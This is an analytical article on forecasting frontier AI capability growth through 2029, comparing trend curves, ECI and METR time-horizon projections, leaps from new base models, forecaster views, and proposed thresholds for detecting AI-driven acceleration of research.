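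Whether the acceleration continues depends on two opposing effects. Better models speed up research, but further improvements usually take more work once researchers have found the easy ones. METR had expected this growing difficulty, and the need for ever more compute, to prevent a large acceleration. In July 2026, METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper that models whether the feedback between better models and faster research could be strong enough to sustain itself.

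Suppose one leap takes 10 months of research and the next requires 50% more work. If the model from the first leap makes research 30% faster, the next leap takes 11.5 months; if it makes research 60% faster, 9.4 months. Whether a given speedup shortens the interval depends on how quickly research gets harder.

Faster research also doesn't shorten every stage equally. If AI doubled the pace at which pretraining methods improve, starting from Epoch AI's high estimate of that pace, a laboratory could have ten times the effective compute after about 6 months instead of 8 to 10. But it would still need months to run the training, and then more time for post-training and safety tests. It might therefore keep the same schedule and make each leap larger. Thomas similarly points out in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that METR's figure of 1.9 doesn't indicate when the next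 Claude model will come out.

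## What do past trends and forecasters imply for 2027 to 2029?

A forecaster can extrapolate from the past rate of improvement without knowing when the next base model will come out. The forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve, because a straight line, an accelerating curve and a curve that levels off may all fit the past about equally well but diverge widely after three years.

### Which curve predicts best?

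In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves by fitting each to older results and checking how well it predicted newer ones. It did this for four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the WeirdML coding test.

The simplest curve was a straight line, which means constant progress. Another used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third allowed one bend, at whatever date fitted best. The other five curved upwards, from a slight logarithmic acceleration to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

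For the ECI, the researchers first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later ones. They then added one more result to the fit and repeated the test until they ran out of data. They judged the curves mainly by their errors in the six months after each fit's last data point.

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit the data best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. In a later analysis of the ECI alone, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models gain 14 points a year and non-reasoning models gain 6. On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best, so there was no sign of acceleration.

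The jump is evidence for leaps, but it came with reasoning models, the first of which reportedly used an old base model. Epoch AI adds that several things changed within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more inference compute, so the result doesn't isolate one cause. The date of the jump is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the ECI accelerated by 90% in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and that the time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

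The study has important gaps as a basis for forecasting to 2029. It tested predictions over months, not years. Several accelerating curves did almost as well as the separate lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. None of the eight curves levels off or includes repeated leaps, so the study can't rule out either pattern.

Epoch AI also warns that the faster rate may not apply to work whose results are harder to check than those of programming and mathematics. Even WeirdML, a programming test, may have shown no acceleration because laboratories have not focused on its format, which allows five attempts and no outside tools. Forecasters therefore have less reason to expect the faster rate in AI's ability to give legal advice or manage a project.

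### How far can METR's trend be extended?

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than an index because it is measured in hours of human work. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. A correction in March lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly around four months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a doubling "roughly every four months", and the UK's AI Security Institute found 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80% success.

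Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Here is where it would lead at three doubling times, with 40 hours in a working week and 2,000 in a working year:

| Doubling time | February 2027 | February 2028 | February 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | 1 week | 4 weeks | 14 weeks |
| 4 months | 2.4 weeks | 19 weeks | 3 years |
| 3 months | 5 weeks | 1.5 years | 25 years |

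All three doubling times have some support in METR's data, yet by 2029 the longest horizon they imply is almost 90 times the shortest. In October 2025, Ho and colleagues used their own capability scores to project a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The 17-week estimate is between the horizons that doubling times of 6.5 and four months would give for that date.

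METR can no longer check these projections with its current tasks. In May 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and said measurements above that were unreliable. A 12-hour horizon that doubles every three months passes 16 hours in less than six weeks, so METR lost the ability to measure the trend soon after Opus 4.6 came out.

Mythos Preview's time horizon may have been well above 16 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog analysis from spring 2026, notes that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that Anthropic expected to take an expert more than 40 hours. But three tasks are far too few to establish a horizon.

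### Could the exponential trend be two S-curves?

Growth can look exponential even when everything that contributes to it eventually levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, propose that this is happening with METR's time horizon. They multiply an S-curve for the base model by a term containing an S-curve for reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

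Both S-curves depend on the release date, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. For a model that doesn't use reasoning, the bracket equals 1. An S-curve grows almost exponentially at first, reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, and then flattens. Ge and colleagues multiply the two curves because reasoning needs a strong base model and makes that model much more useful.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect:

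| Year | Base | Multiplier from reasoning | Horizon | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | – |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 4.0 times |
| 3 | 20 | 1.5 | 30 | 3.8 times |
| 4 | 28 | 4 | 112 | 3.7 times |
| 5 | 30 | 14 | 420 | 3.8 times |
| 6 | 30 | 24 | 720 | 1.7 times |
| 7 | 30 | 26 | 780 | 1.1 times |

The base model has nearly stopped improving by year 4, but improvements in reasoning keep growth almost perfectly exponential through the first five years. Growth then ends within two years because no third technology follows.

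Ge and colleagues also prove a version of this for any number of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product of the curves grows exponentially at first, then more slowly each time another curve passes its inflection point. After the last inflection point, it can at most quadruple. Exponential progress therefore continues only if there are new breakthroughs. This is close to the leap account, except that here a leap can come from a new method or a new base model.

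Ge and colleagues fitted the model to METR's results for 15 record-setting systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It puts the inflection point for base models on 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. Its average squared error was 204, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This is a weak test because the S-curve model has six main parameters and the exponential has two, the two fits aimed to minimise different errors, and Ge and colleagues measured the errors on the same data they had fitted. They consider both a plateau and continued exponential growth plausible.

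Ge and colleagues also fitted one simple S-curve to the horizons, with an inflection point on 6 June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 214 minutes on METR's revised tasks. If the curve was at half its ceiling in June, the ceiling can't be much above twice GPT-5's horizon, or about seven hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, so the single S-curve failed in the same month the paper appeared.

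The model with two S-curves is harder to test, because its forecast is almost the same as METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, and METR's tasks stopped giving reliable measurements just before then. Extrapolating from GPT-5's horizon at METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days gives about seven hours for February 2026. Both forecasts were too low for that month, which doesn't show which will be closer later. After its inflection point in June 2026, the S-curve model allows the horizon to grow less than fourfold in total.

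Other measures show no plateau yet. The ECI record rose by about 4.5 points between June and September 2026, slightly faster than 14 points a year. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February 2026 than before, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that base models passed their inflection point in 2024. But a few months of data can't rule out a plateau that was expected to begin only in summer 2026.

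### The Epoch Capabilities Index in 2029

The ECI record was 150 when GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and 167 when GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI's longer trend is 14 points a year. The table extends both rates from Astra's score, together with a slower and a faster one:

| Date | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 16 points a year | 18 points a year |
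|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | 173 | 181 | 183 | 185 |
| September 2028 | 179 | 195 | 199 | 203 |
| September 2029 | 185 | 209 | 215 | 221 |

Six points a year is the rate for non-reasoning models and represents a marked slowdown. The fastest rate, about 18 points a year, comes from the latest data, in which the record rose from 150.3 to 167 between October 2025 and September 2026. That is 1.4 times the rate over the previous 13 months, which was about 13 points a year. METR's estimate of the recent acceleration across all developers is also 1.4. Both figures are rough, but they come from different indices.

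We can't tell from a score of 209 what a model can do, but we can compare the projected gains with the 24 points by which GPT-5 outscored GPT-4. At 14 to 16 points a year, the best model of September 2029 would be ahead of GPT-6 Astra by 1.8 to 2 times that gap, and at 6 points a year by only three quarters of it.

A past forecast gives some idea of how far to trust such extrapolations. Ho and colleagues expected progress of 0.55 raw units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. This converts to about 12.5 ECI points a year, with an interval of 10 to 15, based on the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The rate since GPT-5 has been slightly above that interval. With today's data, their estimate for October 2028 would be higher.

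Astra's score may already be an outdated starting point, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released strong models since then. But at these rates the record should have reached about 170 by mid-November, so only a score clearly above that would raise the forecast. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test. Thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2 is a variant of what METR called Model 3, and that Anthropic also has an unreleased Model 4.

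The index may change before 2029. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new way of fitting it that gives better-justified margins of error. The fit uses an S-shaped curve that reaches 100% only at infinite capability, so a perfect score is usually counted as slightly lower. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, counting it as 99% puts the model 4.6 raw units above the benchmark's difficulty, while counting it as 99.9% puts the model 6.9 units above. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) argues that this choice affects the new index. The choice will matter more as models get perfect scores on more tests, unless researchers keep adding harder ones.

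### How leaps affect a forecast for a single date

The industry's top ECI score has risen surprisingly smoothly. All 13 records from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 are within about 2 points of a straight line that rises by 14 points a year. At that rate, 2 points is less than two months of progress. One reason is that several companies take turns setting the record, so when one company is between leaps, another may have just made its own.

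A single laboratory's progress can be much less even. Suppose that a laboratory starts at 167 and averages 14 points a year, of which a little under half comes from steady gains and the rest from 6-point leaps about every 10 months. The intervals between new base models have varied a lot, so the number of leaps before a given date is uncertain:

| Leaps before the date | Score in September 2027 | Score in September 2029 |
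|---|---|---|
| 0 | 174 | – |
| 1 | 180 | – |
| 2 | 186 | 199 |
| 3 | – | 205 |
| 4 | – | 211 |
| 5 | – | 217 |

If the laboratory instead gained a steady 14 points a year, it would score 181 in 2027 and 209 in 2029. One leap more or less changes the score by about 6 points, or about five months of average progress. In a forecast for September 2027, that is far more than the 2-point difference between average rates of 14 and 16 points a year. By 2029 that difference grows to 6 points, as much as one leap. If the rate could be anywhere from 6 to 18 points a year, it affects the 2027 forecast about as much as the number of leaps does, and the 2029 forecast twice as much as the number of leaps does.

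Progress across the industry could also become less smooth. AI labs tend to get new hardware at about the same time, so several might release larger base models within a few months of each other and then make only small improvements for a while.

Forecasters may also mistake a leap for a new trend. After Mythos Preview came out, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered what would happen if progress stayed three times as fast as before, roughly the middle of Anthropic's estimates. Time horizons would double every month. Starting from an estimated 87 hours for Mythos Preview, they would exceed five working years by the end of 2026 and reach 300 years by mid-2027. The blog's author thought this unlikely, and Mythos 5 soon improved on Mythos Preview at only about the old rate.

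Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, think a faster rise is possible. In an undated snapshot of *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, they gave the range from 170 to 175 the highest probability, 28%. If the record rose by 14 to 16 points a year, it would end 2026 at about 172. Traders put the chance of 175 or more at about 45%, although this would require a gain of 8 points in the four months after Astra. They also gave scores below 165 a chance of almost 10%, so the snapshot probably predates Astra.

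### What forecasters expect

Few published forecasts give a future ECI score. Most give a date for some event, and the events differ so much that the dates are hard to compare.

Two of the forecasts below concern AI that automates its own development. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, models when AI will automate all AI research. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), the project's Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave his odds for such self-automating AI in May 2026, as The Decoder reported.

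The other forecasts are broader. Anthropic's forecast is in *When AI builds itself*. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). Toby Ord's view comes from a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his work. Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines its users' predictions, and the dates here are as of 26 July 2026.

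| Forecaster | Event | Timing | Condition or assumption | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's model, with inputs from *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* | AI can automate all AI research | August 2027, or February 2027 | Time horizons double every two months, or every month | Acceleration |
| Jack Clark | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 | None given | Acceleration |
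| Anthropic | AI can do tasks that take a person weeks | 2027 | Time horizons keep doubling about every four months | Smooth |
| Toby Ord | Progress slows appreciably | From 2027 | None given | Slowdown |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | The site's definition | None given |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | A stricter definition | None given |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Artificial general intelligence | Median of 2050 | It arrives before 2100 | None given |
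| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Artificial general intelligence | Median of 2047 | It arrives before 2100 | None given |

Where these forecasts assume a path, it is smooth growth, acceleration or a slowdown. None relies on leaps from new base models.

The dates in the first row come from a test by the blog's author and are not the AI Futures Project's forecast. The author changed one input to see how much earlier the date would be if progress accelerated, and kept the other settings at their defaults. The group's doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months should give a later date. The author personally puts roughly even odds on AI being able to automate all AI research before 2028 if regulation and other obstacles mostly don't slow progress, but thinks interruptions are quite likely.

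Anthropic's forecast is the least demanding in the table. At a four-month doubling time, a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 becomes 2.4 working weeks a year later. Even with a doubling time of 6.5 months, the horizon reaches one working week. The forecast could come true even if progress slowed considerably, but METR would need much longer tasks to confirm it.

The experts' median of 2050 is late partly because the definition is strict. To count, AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A model could transform programming well before it met that standard in all of them. The 2050 median is also conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that such AI exists. The panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80%, and half of this gives about a 40% chance by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent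 benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The slowdown Ord expects fits his analysis of reasoning models. He found that most of the gain from reinforcement learning in Claude 3.7 came from letting it write longer answers. Each further gain of that kind requires several times as much inference compute, so it eventually becomes too expensive. Recent data don't show a slowdown, but Ord's forecast only starts in 2027.

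### Will AI make progress faster still?

The earliest dates depend on AI speeding up AI research. This effect is hard to forecast because researchers who accept the same productivity figures can still disagree about what follows from them.

In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes two ways to convert this into a rate of progress. Anthropic calculated that the company's overall pace would double only if the gain were about ten times larger, because research also needs compute to test ideas. Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast.

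As a simple illustration, suppose that overall pace is proportional to productivity raised to a fixed power. We can choose the power to match each estimate:

| Productivity compared with no AI | Pace on Anthropic's estimate | Pace on Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.3 times | 1.75 times |
| 12 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 40 times | 2 times | 4.4 times |

By autumn 2026, users of Anthropic's strongest internal model reported a twelvefold gain. METR's guess about AI's contribution implies that AI had sped the company up about 1.6-fold, which matches Anthropic's column. But both figures are very uncertain, so the match may be a coincidence.

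The difference matters a lot for 2027 to 2029, because tripling the pace would take a productivity gain of about 15-fold on Greenblatt's estimate and about 350-fold on Anthropic's. One more generation of better tools might be enough for a 15-fold gain, but a 350-fold gain would require AI to take over nearly all of the research work, and a shortage of compute for experiments might still limit progress.

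METR thinks the pace could increase further by default, according to a statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat. It also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, though The Indian Express quotes it as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Zvi says a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully automates its own development less than a year away, but he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could run into limits.

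Anthropic and outsiders disagree about how much AI progress has already accelerated. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger its threshold for automated research. thezvi objects that this decision is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before.

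Forecasters who expected little acceleration in 2026 were wrong. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. Their error is a reason to take faster scenarios seriously, but it doesn't show that the acceleration will continue. Simply multiplying the ECI's 14 points a year by 1.9 would apply one company's estimate to the whole industry.

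## What observations would tell the competing accounts apart?

Leaps and a steady climb can lead to almost the same industry-wide score on the ECI, so the 2029 score won't settle much by itself. The accounts differ more in what they predict for individual laboratories. It also helps to decide in advance which results would count against each claim, since otherwise people can make almost any release fit their account afterwards. The cut-offs below involve some judgement, and results that fall between them would leave the question open.

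| Claim | What to compare | Supports it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New base models bring leaps | Gains above expectation, for first releases on new bases and for later releases | First releases do better by at least 4.5 points, with three releases in each group | No difference, with at least six in each group |
| 2. They arrive every nine to twelve months | Time between the dates on which a laboratory finishes training its new bases | At least 6 of 10 gaps in the range | 3 or fewer of 10 |
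| 3. Further training adds more per month than the leaps do | Share of the total gain that comes from updates, over three base models | At least 60% | 40% or less |
| 4. Both patterns persist | The ECI record at the end of 2027, and new results on the tests above | A record of at least 183, and new releases still pass the tests | A record below 175, or new bases that no longer stand out |

### How to measure a leap

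A new model's expected score is its laboratory's best earlier score plus the gain that the usual rate of progress would have produced by the new release date. The model's surprise is its actual score minus this expected score. The leap can be estimated as the average surprise for first releases on new base models minus the average surprise for later releases in the same lineages.

Comparing every model with one fixed trend line would understate the leap. If a laboratory's leaps are 6 points, it starts each cycle about 3 points above the line and ends it about 3 points below. Measured against the line, its first releases would therefore be only about 3 points higher than its average later release.

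Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the base model. If surprises within each group typically scatter by s points, the standard error of the difference is:

standard error = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of releases in the two groups. With three releases in each and a scatter of 2 points, the standard error is about 1.6 points. A 6-point leap is 3.7 times that and would usually be detectable. A 2-point leap is only 1.2 times the standard error, and chance alone would produce a difference that large more than one time in five. With so few releases, the usual 5% significance test requires a difference of about 4.5 points.

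Reliably detecting a 2-point leap would take about 16 releases in each group. If three laboratories each trained a new base model every ten months, they would need more than four years to produce 16.

### A trial run on OpenAI and Anthropic

We can try the test with Epoch AI's table of scores from early September 2026. The expected gains below assume 14 points a year. Astra's score comes from a later edition of the index.

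| Release | ECI | Gain over OpenAI's previous best | Expected gain | Surprise | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 3.3 | 4.8 | −1.5 | New (inferred, disputed) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 156.2 | 2.9 | 2.1 | +0.8 | GPT-5.2's (inferred) |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | −0.8 | GPT-5.2's (inferred) |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 2.2 | 1.9 | +0.3 | New (disclosed) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 2.4 | 3.0 | −0.6 | GPT-5.5's (inferred from the name) |
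| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 5.9 | 2.1 | +3.8 | New (inferred) |

The first releases on new bases have an average surprise of +0.9 points, and the later ones −0.2. The 1.1-point difference is less than one standard error and depends heavily on one model, Astra. Without Astra, the later releases did slightly better.

We can add five public Anthropic releases. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, which probably introduced new bases, had surprises of +0.9 and +4.3. Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, which may all share Opus 4.5's base, had surprises of +2.2, −1.7 and +0.2. With both companies included, the difference between new-base releases and the others is about 1.5 points, with a 95% range from −1 to 4. If the inferred lineages are right, new bases are unlikely to have brought leaps that average 6 points, though individual leaps may be that large. The data are consistent with an average leap of 3 points or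 with no leap at all.

Nesov's idea that OpenAI spreads its leaps over later versions needs a different test, because it predicts faster progress after a new base arrives. OpenAI's score rose at a yearly rate of 13.8 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and a little more slowly on the newer base, at 11.3 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. But each period lasted less than three months, so an error of 2 points in either gain would change its yearly rate by about 9 points. Settling the question would take data from several more lineages.

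### Timing new base models

Safety tests and commercial delays affect release dates, so the cadence test should use the date a laboratory finished pretraining. When only a knowledge cutoff and a release date are available, the result can be too imprecise to use. For example, TecAdmin gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November. If the model has a new base, Anthropic could have finished training it at any time in those five months, or could have pretrained the base earlier and added recent text by mid-training. That uncertainty is larger than the three-month width of the claimed range, nine to twelve months.

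Three laboratories that follow the claimed schedule would produce about ten gaps by the end of 2029. OpenAI's gaps between release dates have ranged from about 4 to 14 months. If every length in that range were equally likely, about 30% of gaps would fall between 9 and 12 months, and the chance of six or more out of ten doing so would be only about 5%, which is why the threshold is six. An average of 10 months is weaker evidence, because alternating gaps of 5 and 15 months would also produce it.

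### Comparing gains from further training

The simplest measure for broad specialisation is the share of a laboratory's total gain that comes from updates to existing bases. OpenAI gained 17 points from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. If the lineages in the table are right, the updates (GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol) contributed 5.6 of those points, or a third, which would count against Claim 3. If GPT-5.2 also used an existing base, updates contributed 8.9 points, or just over half. Either way, there are too few base models here to decide between the accounts, and some of the gain at each new base's release probably came from better post-training.

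A check for narrow specialisation should compare specialised and general models that start from the same score on the same test, because a percentage point doesn't always represent the same improvement. On an S-shaped curve, going from 50% to 73% takes about as much extra capability as going from 88% to 95%. Converting each score p, written as a fraction, to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), largely corrects for this.

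OpenAI's cybersecurity model GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 3.8 points higher than its starting model, and GPT-6 Cyber scored 8.3 points higher than its own. The advantage more than doubled in points, but in log-odds it rose only from 0.28 to 0.36. Even the log-odds comparison is rough, because the two tests differ.

Comparing three or more generations of models on one unchanged test would be more informative. If the specialised models' advantage in log-odds keeps growing for at least a year, they are improving faster. If it stays constant, they started ahead but are improving at the same rate.

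### What the end of 2027 could show

From 167 in September 2026, the ECI record would reach about 186 by the end of 2027 at 14 points a year and 188 at 16, but only 175 at 6. Allowing a few points for error gives these predictions:

| Account | ECI record at the end of 2027 | Results within laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Continued leaps | 183 to 191 | First releases on new bases clearly exceed expectations, and later releases don't |
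| Steady climb | 183 to 191 | First releases and later ones exceed expectations about equally often and by similar amounts |
| Plateau | Below 175 | Larger base models come out but add little, and updates do too |

A record between 175 and 183 would mean slower progress but not a plateau. A record above 191 would probably mean that progress had accelerated, but we would still need the results within laboratories to tell whether it came in leaps. A low record could also occur because laboratories had paused training or withheld their best models, so it should count as a plateau only if at least two of them have released larger base models by then.

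If three laboratories each release a new base model every ten months, they would add about four new base models to the trial run's five. With nine releases in each group, the standard error would fall to about 0.9 points, and an average leap of 3 points should usually be detectable. A first answer on Claim 1 is therefore realistic by the end of 2027, if laboratories disclose which base model each release was built on.

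*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) makes seven dated predictions in a similar form. One is that by December 2026, the five best models on SWE-bench Verified, the coding test, will score within 2 points of each other, while their scores on GPQA Diamond, the science test, will differ by more than 5. The prediction fails if the coding scores differ by more than 5 points. The paper also reports that five later models fell within its 95% prediction interval, but this test was too easy to pass, because the interval extends 16 points on either side and would include almost any strong model.

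### How the data can mislead

Forecasters often keep only models that set a record, which removes disappointing releases. The OpenAI table has this flaw because it omits GPT-5.1, which came three months after GPT-5 and scored 0.4 points lower, a surprise of −4.1. Adding it to the later releases raises OpenAI's estimated leap from 1.1 points to 2.0. A model is also more likely to set a record when measurement error raises its score.

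Leaps are also hard to see in industry-wide records, because companies take turns setting them. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the ECI lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Records now come more often but in smaller steps. Fable 5, for example, scored 4.8 points higher than Anthropic's previous best public model but only 0.8 points higher than the previous record, held by GPT-5.5 Pro.

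The frequency of large steps across the industry is also a poor guide to how often any one laboratory makes them. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, Tunguz (2026) finds a median of about 3.5 months between gains of 3 points or more in the record score on the Artificial Analysis index, another composite measure. Three laboratories that each made a leap every ten months would together produce one about every 3.3 months. But the data begin in November 2025, so they cover only a few of these gaps, and Tunguz doesn't link the gains to base models.

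More frequent releases can look like faster progress. Suppose a laboratory steadily improves by 14 points a year but switches from releasing a model every six months to every month. The average age of its latest public model falls from three months to about two weeks, so its public score rises by about 3 extra points during the switch, although the laboratory isn't improving any faster. Periods with more releases also contribute more data points to a fitted curve.

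Epoch AI addresses this by drawing a straight line between successive records and using the line's value for each day. If the record is 150 on 1 January and 156 on 30 June, the value at the end of March is 153 instead of 150. Every day then counts equally, however many models come out. Epoch AI also ran its analysis on records alone, on the main numbered releases and on the best score available each day, and its broad conclusions stayed the same. Interpolation works well for detecting a change in the average pace, but it turns every leap into a gradual rise, so tests of Claim 1 should use the actual releases.

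Saturated tests hide differences between strong models. In Amin's data, the five best models on SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3 points of each other, but their GPQA Diamond scores differed by up to 9.1 points. A large jump in ability would have looked like a minor gain if measured only by the coding test.

The way evaluators run a test can affect scores as much as a new base model. GPT-5.5 Pro, which spends more computation on each answer, scored 3 points higher on the ECI than GPT-5.5. It scored 5.2 points higher than the standard GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.5 scored only 2.2 points higher. Amin found that a higher reasoning setting raised GPT-5.4's science score by 7.8 points relative to the score predicted from its coding result. New test software can have a similar effect, for example by giving a model better tools or more attempts. Evaluators should therefore rerun older models whenever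 they change the software or settings.

Training aimed at a benchmark can make a new base model appear to bring a leap when it hasn't, or hide a real leap if the old base model has had more training on similar tasks. Tests with private questions, or questions written after training ended, reduce this problem. A leap is more convincing if it also appears on tasks that laboratories have had little reason to train models for.

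Globaia, whose website charts the ECI, notes that Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift earlier scores by a few points, so all the scores in a comparison should come from the same edition.

Unknown model lineages may be the hardest problem for outsiders to fix. If GPT-5.2 had an old base, as The Next Web's account implies, the estimate of OpenAI's leap rises from 1.1 points to 2.6. That change is larger than many real differences between models, and further testing of the models' abilities would not settle which estimate is right.

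### A threshold for the rate of improvement

Regulators and companies might want a rule that works without knowing the lineage. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose one for detecting when AI has greatly accelerated its own development. It uses this rate:

rate of improvement = (new model's score − earlier model's score) / time between them

The calculation compares two models from the same company, each the company's best when it was released. The threshold is a rate of progress at least five times the company's baseline, measured over at least three months. If the previous best model is less than three months older, the calculation uses an earlier one. The baseline comes from a fixed past period, because an updated baseline would rise as progress sped up and might never reveal an acceleration.

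In their own policies, OpenAI sets a threshold of progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic sets one of two years of progress in one year. If "several months" means three, both thresholds amount to 12 months of extra progress, because OpenAI's would be 15 months of progress in three months and Anthropic's is 24 months of progress in 12.

Anterola and colleagues apply the rule to Claude Mythos Preview, using scores on Anthropic's own index that they read from a chart. They compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.5 because Opus 4.6 was only two months older than Mythos Preview. The score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. That is 2.7 times the baseline of 16.4 points a year, measured from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With Opus 4.6 as the earlier model, the ratio would have been 3.3, which is also below five.

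A single large enough leap could reach the threshold. At the baseline rate, Anthropic gains about 4.1 points in three months, and a total gain of 20.5 points in that time would trigger the rule. If ordinary progress supplies 4.1 of those points, the leap has to supply the other 16.4, which is about a year of ordinary progress. A 6-point leap would bring the total gain to only about 2.5 times the baseline.

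Without the minimum window, the same 6-point leap would trigger the rule if the new model came out within about 33 days of the last one. Lowering the threshold would also make false alarms more likely. With a twofold threshold over three months, a leap of just 4.1 points would trigger the rule even if the company's research had not sped up.

Measuring the rate of progress again after the leap would help show whether the acceleration was sustained. If it was, the rate should have stayed well above the baseline. Judging by scores from two editions of the index, Anthropic's rate from Mythos Preview to Opus 5 was only about 11 points a year, or 0.7 times the baseline.

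A company could also stay below the threshold by delaying a release. If Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview for another 134 days without improving it, the calculated rate would have halved. Anterola and colleagues therefore prefer to date a model from when it finished training or became available inside the company, and suggest that auditors may have to check capabilities before release. They also acknowledge that the rule can't show whether AI caused an acceleration, since more compute could also cause one, but argue that faster progress may require stronger safeguards whatever its cause.

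### What laboratories could disclose

A few facts about each major release would make these tests much stronger:

- Whether the model has a new base, and if not, which earlier model it shares one with. This would take a single sentence in the safety document.
- When pretraining began and ended, and when staff could first use the finished model.
- The base model's loss on a text that every laboratory uses, preferably in bits per byte.
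- How much compute went into mid-training and post-training, which would test Nesov's assumption about RLVR.
- Scores for the old and new models under the same settings and with the same test software.

Loss would be especially useful because it largely separates the effect of a better base from everything that comes after it. It leaves out long reasoning, which is an advantage for testing Claim 1, although Pachocki's post for OpenAI treats the omission as a weakness. Loss results on several kinds of text would also help rule out an effect of mid-training on code.

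The figures are worth publishing even if they can't be compared between companies. thezvi argues that the change in loss from model to model within one family matters most at first, and the leap test requires the same comparison. He wants Anthropic and Google to follow OpenAI in publishing such figures, but notes that Anthropic recently sold shares to the public and that securities rules may make this hard for the company until its quiet period ends on 14 December 2026.
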